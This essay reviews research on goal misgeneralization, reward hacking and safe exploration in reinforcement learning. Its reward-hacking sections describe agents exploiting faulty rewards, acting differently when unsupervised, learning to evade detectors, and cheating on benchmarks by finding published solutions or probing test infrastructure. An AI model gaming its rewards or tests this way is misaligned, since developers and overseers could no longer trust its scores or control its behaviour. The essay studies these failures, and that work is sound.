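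A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agt is larger than p_dev. In a small gridworld, a policy that kept walking to the goal's old location had negative logarithms of 14.1 for p_agt ("agent") and 30 for p_dev ("device"), so the "agent" explanation was about e^15.9, or 8 million, times as likely. For a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere, the values were 72 and 69, which favored "device".

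This test separates the two failures well on a small grid, where the possible goals are the squares. A video game has no obvious list of goals to average over, and the calculation quickly becomes impossible. In the team's larger experiments, people therefore watch the agent and propose a goal that would explain its behavior.

### Coins, cheese and keys

For these experiments, the team modified Procgen, a free set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. In one of the games, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the team moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

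The agent did not ignore the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible and could only be hit by accident. Their agent missed it somewhat less often.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent go for it much more often, and randomizing more levels helped further. These were the only levels where running to the end and getting the coin were different goals.

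Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and obtained the same failure. They then varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level during training. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent learned to find coins anywhere in the level. The training levels need not include every possible position, as long as the coin's position varies enough to make running to the end a poor strategy.

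The team also used a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. To see how much variation would correct this, they placed the cheese at random within a region at that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer always led it to the cheese during training.

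In a second maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, so the agent had to choose between the old color and the old shape. It chose the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Whether this is a mistake is debatable, because nothing in training indicated whether color or shape mattered. The same objection applies to the basic CoinRun experiment, where "get the coin" and "reach the end" described everything the agent had experienced equally well. Langosco and colleagues accepted this and concluded that a correct reward function is not enough to determine what an agent will do in a new setting.

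Their last game, keys and chests, is harder to dismiss. Each key opens one chest, and the agent earns points only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless, yet the agent routinely went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that show the keys it already has.

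In this game, the training reward did distinguish between the two goals, because picking up a key never earned a point. The agent had learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to the reward. The paper gives no success rate for this experiment, so this result is less precise than the others.

### Two parts of an agent with different goals

The CoinRun agent has two parts. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and the actor chooses the moves. During training, the actor learns from the critic's estimates, so one might expect the two parts to share a goal.

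The team showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin and some without. Its value estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the coin made no noticeable difference. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall at the end, where the coin had always been.

They then made that wall permeable. The actor walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and then fell, so an actor pursuing what the critic valued should have stopped there. The actor's goal was to move right and the critic's was to be at the wall, so neither had learned the goal of getting the coin.

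Correcting the critic might therefore not be enough to correct the agent's behavior. The least predictable result in the paper is that two parts of one agent learned different wrong goals. Earlier writers had discussed agents that learn the wrong goal, but that idea alone did not imply this result.

### A dispute over terms

The team first called the problem "objective robustness failure". In June 2021, they described the experiments in a forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), and published a separate post about terminology at the same time. The short version listed for ICML 2021, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, 2021), also used this term. Shah then proposed "goal misgeneralization", which the team adopted for the 2022 paper to avoid having two names for one phenomenon and to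 prevent confusion with badly specified rewards.

The other part of the dispute concerned "inner alignment". Many researchers associated this term with mesa-optimization, in which a trained network internally searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. In a widely discussed 2019 paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that this goal might differ from the one the designers trained for. When the camp team's results came out, Robert Miles presented them in a video called "We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment".

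Langosco and colleagues were more careful, stating that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent can run to the right because of simple learned habits, without any internal search. The researchers acknowledged that goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization could be equivalent under a very broad definition. The video's title is therefore justified only if "inner misalignment" covers any agent that competently pursues an unintended goal.

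### Who did the work

Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco independently had the idea of demonstrating goal misgeneralization. Lee Sharkey suggested Procgen and came up with the CoinRun experiment. Those three and Jacob Pfau trained the agent. James Le was also on the camp team but was not one of the paper's authors.

David Krueger, who had worked with Evans on active RL, joined after the team had released the first version of the paper. He suggested the formal definition and the experiment with the growing cheese region, and did much of the writing. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind ran the gridworld test after the conference's deadline for adding authors. Shah and Hubinger had advised the team throughout. The camp team produced the main demonstrations, while the theory owes more to researchers who were already established.

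In the 2022 paper, Langosco listed the University of Cambridge as his affiliation, Sharkey listed the University of Tübingen, Pfau listed the University of Edinburgh, and Koch listed none. It is unknown which of them were students during the camp, so the project counts as master's-level research only in the broad sense that includes volunteer camps for newcomers.

The project extends the 2016 list only indirectly. The discussion of distributional shift in *Concrete Problems* focused on overconfidence and did not distinguish losing a skill from losing a goal. Langosco and colleagues cite the paper only to explain how their problem differs from a badly specified reward. They took the idea from Hubinger and others, and the game with keys and chests from a 2019 forum post by Matthew Barnett. Their own contribution was to turn an argument into experiments that others could repeat.

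### How others used the experiments

Other researchers repeated the experiments. Shah and colleagues rebuilt the CoinRun experiment and learned something new from it, which is strong evidence of uptake.

*CoinRun* (2023) used the game to test a possible remedy, an algorithm for "concept extrapolation" called ACE. The ACE agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then kept learning, without rewards, on levels with the coin elsewhere, and pursued the coin correctly. This test is easier than the original, in which the agent saw no changed levels beforehand. The approach is suitable only when a designer can let an agent explore its new surroundings before it has to behave correctly.

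*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returned to the keys-and-chests experiment. The camp team had described the agent's mistaken goal only in words, but the 2025 paper defines it as a second reward function that gives points for keys as well as chests, so researchers can score an agent on both goals. Most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly distinguish between the two goals, because an agent that pursues keys still goes on to open the chests. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent makes long detours for keys it cannot use. Researchers can control how much evidence an agent gets about its intended goal by changing the share of such levels in training.

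## Reward hacking: a student study of 2021 and a return to the gridworlds in 2026

In reward hacking, the reward itself is faulty, whereas the CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an early case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), six months after *Concrete Problems* appeared. Their agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

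### Why one boat is not a measurement

The boat example shows that reward hacking can happen, but not how often. Clark and Amodei described one agent in one game and did not report the number of training runs. A weaker agent might have missed the lagoon and finished the race. The example also can't show how far a score can depart from the designer's goal before the difference does harm, and people rarely write posts about games whose scores worked well enough.

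Collecting more anecdotes doesn't show how often reward hacking happens. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a database of 3,607 incidents in which users said an AI agent had misbehaved. A language model labeled 217 of them, or 6 percent, as reward hacking. Calculating the rate across all runs would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

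DeepMind's gridworlds, which include a miniature boat race, added a second score for how well the agent did what the designer wanted. Alexander Pan, then an undergraduate, studied how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable, which the gridworlds had not shown.

### Pan's status and his link to the 2016 list

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote that reward hacking was "widely observed, but not yet systematically studied". They had presented a first version at a workshop in 2021. Pan was affiliated with the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). According to his profile on The Org, he finished his bachelor's degree there and began his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022, so he was an undergraduate when the workshop version appeared. The profile also lists an undated research internship at Berkeley.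 His page on the Future of Life Institute's website lists Steinhardt as his doctoral adviser.

The 2022 paper does not cite *Concrete Problems* (2016). Pan and his coauthors instead cite a newer list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), for the importance of reward hacking. Two of the newer list's four authors, Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*.

### Nine faulty rewards

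Pan and colleagues call the reward an agent trains on the proxy reward, and the measure of what the designer wants the true reward. They used four simulations: highway traffic with some self-driving cars, a government's response to COVID-19, the Atari shooting game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. For these they wrote nine proxies with three kinds of error:

- **Misweighting:** the proxy has the right terms but gives one too little weight, such as the penalty for acceleration.
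- **Ontological error:** the proxy measures the same idea with a different quantity, such as average speed instead of average commute time.
- **Wrong scope:** the proxy covers only part of the system, such as speeds near a highway entrance.

The table shows what happened to the true reward as the agents' neural networks became larger.

| Simulation | Proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
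| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
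| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes, gradually |

Rewarding average speed shows how a reasonable proxy can fail. Suppose ten cars are on a highway and an eleventh, controlled by the agent, is about to merge. If it merges, all eleven slow to 24 meters per second and cover the next 1,200 meters in 50 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other ten drive at 30 meters per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed rises from 24 to 300 / 11, or about 27.3 meters per second. But if the stopped car takes ten minutes to get through, the average trip lengthens from 50 seconds to (400 + 600) / 11, or about 91 seconds. In the simulation, agents with small networks merged, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp.

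### What more capable agents did

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in its 2021 workshop version, varied the agents' ability by changing the size of their networks, the precision of their actions and the quality of their observations. The 2022 version also varied the length of training.

Network size had the clearest effect. Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. In four cases, the agent switched to a different strategy at a certain size and the true reward dropped sharply. They call this a phase transition. Someone extrapolating from only the smaller networks would not have expected the drop.

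The other tests support the conclusion less strongly. More precise control of acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic, and more virus testing lowered it slightly in the COVID-19 simulation. The agent did not earn clearly more proxy reward in either case, so it is hard to say that it got better at exploiting the proxy. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The proxy in that test appears to be the misweighted one that the table lists as harmless, so a proxy's safety can depend on which kind of ability improves.

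Most of the proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, even in agents that exploited them. The correlation was higher early in training than at the end, so a designer who checked a proxy against an agent's early behavior would have found little wrong with it.

Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because early restrictions may be unpopular. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, but the extra insulin, at $0.32 per unit, cost more than the emergency visits it avoided, at $1,350 each. Many doctors would consider the "proxy", health risk, the better goal. Without these two cases, three of the remaining seven proxies caused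 a failure, all of them in traffic.

### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

In practice, a designer may rarely or never observe the true reward. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic.

Their simple detectors measure how differently the two policies would act in the same situations. If P and Q are the two policies' probabilities for each action and M is their average, one such measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

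JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

If both policies brake with probability 0.9, the result is 0. If one brakes with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, it is 0.37. The maximum is 0.69. One detector averages this value over an episode. Another takes the range of a related measure, the Hellinger distance, over the episode.

Each percentage below is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

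| Task | Acceptable / problematic policies | Average JSD | Range of Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 3 / 7 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 7 / 9 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed for commute time | 16 / 7 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 3 / 9 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, no political cost | 7 / 6 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

No detector worked everywhere, and the samples were small. The 88.9 percent for the bottleneck means the detector ranked 24 of 27 pairs correctly. One of the researchers also labeled the policies by hand and left out the ambiguous ones, which makes the task easier than it would be in use. A more basic problem is that these detectors measure difference from the trusted policy rather than harm, so a much better policy would also look suspicious.

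Pan and colleagues suggested using a detector during training to remove unwanted behavior, but warned that the agent would then learn to evade it. The Road Runner agent at Oxford had already learned to evade its Blocker.

The study extends the 2016 list. One could have predicted that better agents would exploit a faulty reward more, but not which proxies would be harmless or that the failures would be so abrupt. The evidence that others took up the study is mainly citations, for example in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) by Joar Skalse, David Krueger and others. These don't show whether anyone else used the detection task. Pan later co-wrote papers on agents that trade ethical behavior for reward in text games and on reward hacking by language models, and now works on safety at the AI company xAI.

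### The 2017 gridworlds as text

By 2026, researchers had found many cases of reward hacking in commercial language models, but they could not retrain those models to study the causes. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) wanted a cheap setting where they could produce reward hacking on demand, so they returned to DeepMind's nine gridworlds. They did the work in SPAR, a mentoring program for AI safety research. They were affiliated with Koç University in Istanbul and the University of California, Berkeley, but it is unknown whether either was a student.

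The gridworld software can draw each grid in text characters, which a language model can read. At each step the model received the grid, a history of the last four steps and the available actions, and chose a move. Çağatan and Zhao left the goal, the rewards and the safety rules out of the prompt because a model might otherwise recognize a well-known test and repeat the safe answer. They also cut episodes from 100 steps to 50, so some totals cannot be compared with those from 2017.

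They tested four models without training them on the grids. Each entry gives the average visible reward, then the average score on the hidden performance function.

| Environment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Off-switch | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |
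| Box | 37.4 / 28.5 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Boat race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Tomato watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

The absent-supervisor results support a weaker claim than Çağatan and Zhao's conclusion that models exploit faulty rewards even without training. The shortcut takes three moves and earns 47 points, or 17 if a supervisor is there to impose the penalty. The detour always earns 41. An agent that takes the shortcut only when unsupervised would average 44 points of visible reward. The models took it whether or not they were supervised, which gives at most 32 on average, less than they would have earned by always taking the safe detour. This looks like a failure to account for the penalty rather than exploitation of a loophole.

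In the box environment, however, Çağatan and Zhao understated their result. They saw no large gap between the two scores, but the largest possible penalty there is only 10 points, for a box in a corner. With a gap of 9.5, Qwen3-Thinking must have left the box in a corner in at least 90 percent of episodes.

Qwen3-Thinking got the highest hidden score in the off-switch environment by accident. It mistook the tile that can halt the agent for an item to collect, walked straight into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the item up. The performance function rewarded it for not resisting interruption.

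In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off one arrow tile and continued even after noting that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-Thinking completed laps. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-Instruct that its task was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They stressed that this was still far below Qwen3-Thinking's 48.4. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap, so much of the original failure probably came from not being told the task.

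### Why the remedies failed

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the grids. They used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model play the same episode several times and compares the results. Suppose a group of four unsupervised attempts contains three detours worth 41 points each and one shortcut worth 47. The shortcut is 4.5 points above the average of 42.5 and each detour is 1.5 below it, so training makes the shortcut more likely.

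Before training, these models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, with no comparable gap between the two. After training, the visible reward was well above the hidden score in the absent supervisor environment. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies:

- Larger models kept the same loop in the boat race.
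- An algorithm that assigns credit to single steps instead of whole episodes made no difference.
- A prompt that told the model to explore and to question the obvious move only delayed the shortcut.
- A history of ten steps instead of two did not help the model notice its own repetition.
- A small bonus for randomness changed nothing, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

They attributed the failures to a lack of exploration, because the model knows enough to find a rewarding strategy at once and so never tries the safe one. The rewards suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the safe strategy earns no more than the unsafe one. A lap of the boat race takes eight moves and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per move. Stepping on and off one arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two moves, which is the same rate, so a model that discovered laps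 would have no reason to switch. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more visible reward than the safe route, and better exploration would only lead the model to it sooner.

The largest model appears to have learned to take the shortcut only when unsupervised. It reached about 40 points of visible reward and 25 of hidden performance, close to the 44 and 29 of an agent that follows exactly this strategy.

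Exploration is a better explanation in the island environment, where the two scores are identical. Several models learned to walk into the water, because drowning early lost them fewer points than wandering for the whole episode. One 14-billion-parameter model found the goal, but others of the same size did not. In the lava world, training worked at every size.

### One-bit warnings on the same grids

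Two months earlier, Gallego had tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five of these grids to find out how little feedback a model needs to discover a hidden safety rule. The model plans a whole episode, and the software then flags the dangerous steps without indicating why they were dangerous or by how much. After three episodes, the model rewrites a short list of rules for itself. It does this three times, and its weights never change.

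In the box environment, both models found the detour and typically reached the best hidden score of 43, compared with 35 when they reflected on reward alone. One rule they wrote was that entering the box's square "from the north is dangerous". In the absent supervisor environment, Gemini reached 41 in every run. Gallego reports the same score for Claude in the text, but the median in the results table is 25.

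False warnings on half of all harmless steps reduced hidden performance by only 15 percent on average, though by 59 percent in the absent supervisor gridworld.

Gallego also argued that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. In the boat race, Claude went clockwise by default and earned 10 points of visible reward and 20 of hidden performance. After this reflection, its median scores were −5 and −10. Gallego called this reward hacking, but the visible reward fell too, so the model had found a worse strategy. The comparison was also slightly unfair because Gallego prompted the model to look for safety warnings but gave it the message "No safety warnings" for every episode, including the dangerous ones.

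A stricter objection is that the warnings come from the hidden performance function, which Leike and colleagues did not want agents to see. Gallego replied that a reviewer can often recognize a dangerous action without being able to state the rule behind it. That makes the experiment a test of scalable oversight, a problem the 2017 suite left out.

### Reproduction or extension?

Neither 2026 paper reproduces the original experiments, since neither trains the algorithms that DeepMind used. DeepMind's agents started with no knowledge, whereas a language model has already learned from its training data what arrows and water usually mean. That data may also include the grids themselves, which have been public since 2017. Gallego named the environment "Boat Race" in the prompt. Çağatan and Zhao withheld the names, but a model could still recognize the layouts.

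For the untrained models, the same grid therefore tests what they assume about a situation nobody has explained to them. Qwen3-Thinking's misreading of the off-switch is a new kind of result, because the 2017 agents had no such assumptions. Gallego's measurement of how much one-bit warnings help also extends the 2017 work. Much of the training study is closer to an application of that work. It confirms, with a new kind of agent, Leike and colleagues' argument that training on a faulty reward does not correct the fault.

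### How often current agents cheat

None of these experiments shows how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures this directly. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) gives further results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

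| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences near the top mean little. The gap between the top and the bottom, however, is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

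The rates depend on what counts as cheating, and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the broader point that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, for example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. *Concrete Problems* would have called this a side effect rather than reward hacking.

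Reported rates of cheating also depend on who looks for it and how. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search for cheating in its tests and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly describes its figures as what its tool detected, not as any model's true rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

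Kouremetis audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks and found far more cheating. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent honestly, so about 15 percent of attempts succeeded by cheating. Many had searched the internet for published solutions. With strict rules and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, the share of attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

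## Safety Gym, its free substitutes and the cost of taking part

Gallego, Çağatan and Zhao could return to the 2017 gridworlds because DeepMind had released the code for free. Many student projects on the problem lists also ran on free simulations, which suggests that open-source environments made the field easier to enter. OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from November 2019, is a useful test of that claim. Its code was free, but for almost two years nobody could run it without a license for MuJoCo, a commercial physics simulator.

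### What OpenAI Gym standardized

Safety Gym builds on OpenAI Gym, a collection of RL environments from 2016. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) describes Gym as the main framework behind nearly all modern RL research. Its tasks range from balancing a pole to Atari games and simulated robots, and a program controls all of them with the same few commands. The central one is:

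`observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)`

The program sends an action and gets back what the agent observes next, the reward, whether the episode has ended, and any extra information.

Without a shared interface, connecting 10 algorithms to 20 environments could take 200 pieces of code. With one, it takes 30, because each algorithm and each environment has to support the interface only once. Xintong Yang, a doctoral student at Cardiff University, benefited from this when he and his colleagues rebuilt four of Gym's robot-arm tasks on a different physics engine. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2021) reported in *An Open-Source Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning Environment for Robotic Manipulation with Pybullet* that their training code needed no changes.

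In January 2017, Dario Amodei gave a talk promoting a larger platform for safety research, OpenAI Universe. The platform, then a month old, let agents use games and other programs through the screen, keyboard and mouse. The slides, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, 2017), list the five concrete problems and link to videos for three of them: reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. They define no tasks or scores, so a student would still have had to design the experiment. Safety Gym later supplied tasks and scores for safe exploration.

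### A limit on unsafe steps

Researchers on safe exploration had been using different environments and different ways of scoring agents, so nobody could easily compare their methods. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, proposed constrained RL as a common standard. At each step t, the agent receives a reward rₜ for the task and a separate cost cₜ for unsafe behavior. The problem is to:

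maximize E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

E stands for the average over many episodes, and d is a limit that the designer chooses. In Safety Gym, the cost at each step is normally 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and set d to 25.

Suppose a robot has two routes. The fast one earns 20 points but includes 60 unsafe steps, and the careful one earns 12 points with 10 unsafe steps. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit. But the limit applies to the average, so the robot can take the fast route in 30 percent of episodes and the careful route in the rest. It then averages 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25 unsafe steps and 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 12 = 14.4 points per episode.

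Ordinary RL would subtract a fixed penalty, λ, for each unsafe step. The fast route then scores 20 − 60λ and the careful route 12 − 10λ. These are equal when λ is 0.16, so the robot always takes the fast route if the penalty is smaller and the careful route if it is larger. A designer who wants at most 25 unsafe steps cannot know before training that 0.16 is the critical value.

Lagrangian methods, a common family of constrained algorithms, set the fine for unsafe behavior during training, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

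This standard is much weaker than the one Saunders and colleagues set at Oxford, where a single catastrophe counted as a failure. Most of the robots in Safety Gym trained for 10 million steps, so a run that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would include 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues recognized part of the problem, noting that standard algorithms which learn only from fresh experience must keep having accidents to learn about them.

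Ray and colleagues also addressed a more basic objection, that constrained RL only moves the alignment problem elsewhere, because someone still has to write the cost function and a mistake in it can make the agent unsafe. They replied that software could learn costs from human judgments, as it already learned rewards. They conjectured that learned costs would also transfer between tasks better than learned rewards. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, but a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another.

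Safety Gym does not test this conjecture, because every environment returns its costs directly. It is therefore a benchmark for safe exploration and not for the side-effects problem in the 2016 list, which was hard because nobody could write down everything worth protecting.

### Robots, obstacles and results

The suite has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each can be assigned to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box. On the way it may have to avoid dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars, the wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 environments, and nine more without obstacles help researchers find bugs. The layout changes at the start of every episode, as Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2016 for their experiment with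 vases.

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO ignore the costs, and each has a Lagrangian version. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and others published in 2017, calculates a new penalty at every update. The table gives averages relative to PPO. "Excess cost" counts only unsafe steps above the limit at the end of training. If PPO averaged 60 and another algorithm averaged 32, the other's excess cost would be (32 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 0.2.

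| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate over all of training | Return, Point only | Return, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.436 | 0.688 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.348 | 0.000 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.565 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 1.005 | 0.552 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but gave up most of the return. With the Doggo robot they got almost no return, although Doggo learned to walk well without constraints. Getting Doggo to walk safely was therefore an obvious open problem for anyone who could run the software.

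CPO exceeded the limit in nearly every environment, which contradicted the 2017 results by Achiam and his coauthors. The new comparison does not settle how well CPO works, because Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand, ran each one only three times per environment and left out a component of the original method.

### The MuJoCo license

A copy of MuJoCo's website from the period lists a commercial license and an activation key for licensed users. Yang and colleagues wrote that an institutional license cost at least $3,000 a year and that many small research teams could not afford it. Freethink's *DeepMind's pricey robot simulator is now available for free* gives a maximum of $15,000 a year. Both figures are second-hand and may refer to different kinds of license.

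OpenAI built Safety Gym on MuJoCo even though it already knew about the licensing problem. After releasing Gym, it had heard from many users that the MuJoCo tasks required a paid license, and in 2017 it released Roboschool, a free alternative, so that people could do research "regardless of their budget". According to *RL STaR Platform* (2020), OpenAI later discontinued Roboschool, citing the success of another free simulator, PyBullet.

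The price may have mattered less for students than these figures suggest. By 2017 MuJoCo offered free student licenses for personal and class work, and *Installing MuJoCo to Work With OpenAI Gym Environments* (2024) describes a free one-year license for students and a 30-day trial for everyone else. A master's student could probably have tried Safety Gym at home without paying. The license was a bigger obstacle for people outside universities, such as many volunteers at research camps, and for small groups that needed an institutional license.

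The terms also restricted how people could use the software. *Comparing Popular Simulation Environments in the Scope of Robotics and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that only an academic license permitted MuJoCo inside a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The researchers could not get that license. Containers make it easier to repeat an experiment on another computer, so the restriction made reproduction harder even for some people who could pay.

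Installation could also be difficult, even with a free license. The 2024 installation guide says that the license might be easy to get, but that its author spent many hours the first time matching versions of MuJoCo, Gym and mujoco-py, which connects the other two.

DeepMind bought MuJoCo and made it free on October 18, 2021 (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics*, 2021). At first it released only a ready-to-run version. It released the source code on May 23, 2022, and said it hoped academics and open-source developers would contribute (DeepMind, 2022).

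Safety Gym became popular despite the license. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls it one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe RL. The license may still have kept some people out, since those who gave up because of it would have published nothing to count.

### Free versions by individuals and a university

The free substitutes are better evidence that the MuJoCo license kept some people from taking part, because their makers spent time avoiding it. *Learning to Fly* (2021), which presents a free drone simulator, says the need for a MuJoCo license led people to develop and adopt open-source alternatives.

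riveSunder, in *Open Safety Gym*, called Safety Gym's dependence on MuJoCo "a significant lack" and built 11 tasks with PyBullet. In most of them a robot has to move forward without dropping a rubber duck, a cube or a ball. The author's status is unknown, but one stated aim was to become proficient with PyBullet, so the project was partly training.

The project also included a small test of the argument for separate costs. riveSunder evolved controllers for a two-wheeled robot under three rules. When the rule ignored costs, the best robot drove ahead whether or not it stayed upright. When the rule ranked controllers by cost first, or combined cost and reward into one number, the robots learned to drive upright. A fixed penalty therefore worked on this task, though this does not refute Ray and colleagues, who argued that the right penalty is hard to guess. The original benchmark was committed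 to constraints and had not tested whether costs needed to be kept separate. There is no sign that anyone outside the project used the tasks or followed up the result.

Another free set of environments needed no separate physics simulator. It added constraints to some of Gym's simplest tasks. In one, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart without leaving a permitted area.

Gronauer (2021) published a more complete substitute, *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, at the Technical University of Munich. Gronauer (2022) describes 16 environments and tests five algorithms on them, giving later users results to compare with their own. It is unknown whether Gronauer was a student. By August 2024 the code had 62 stars and 13 forks on GitHub. The 2022 survey of trustworthy RL lists *Bullet-Safety-Gym* among its benchmarks.

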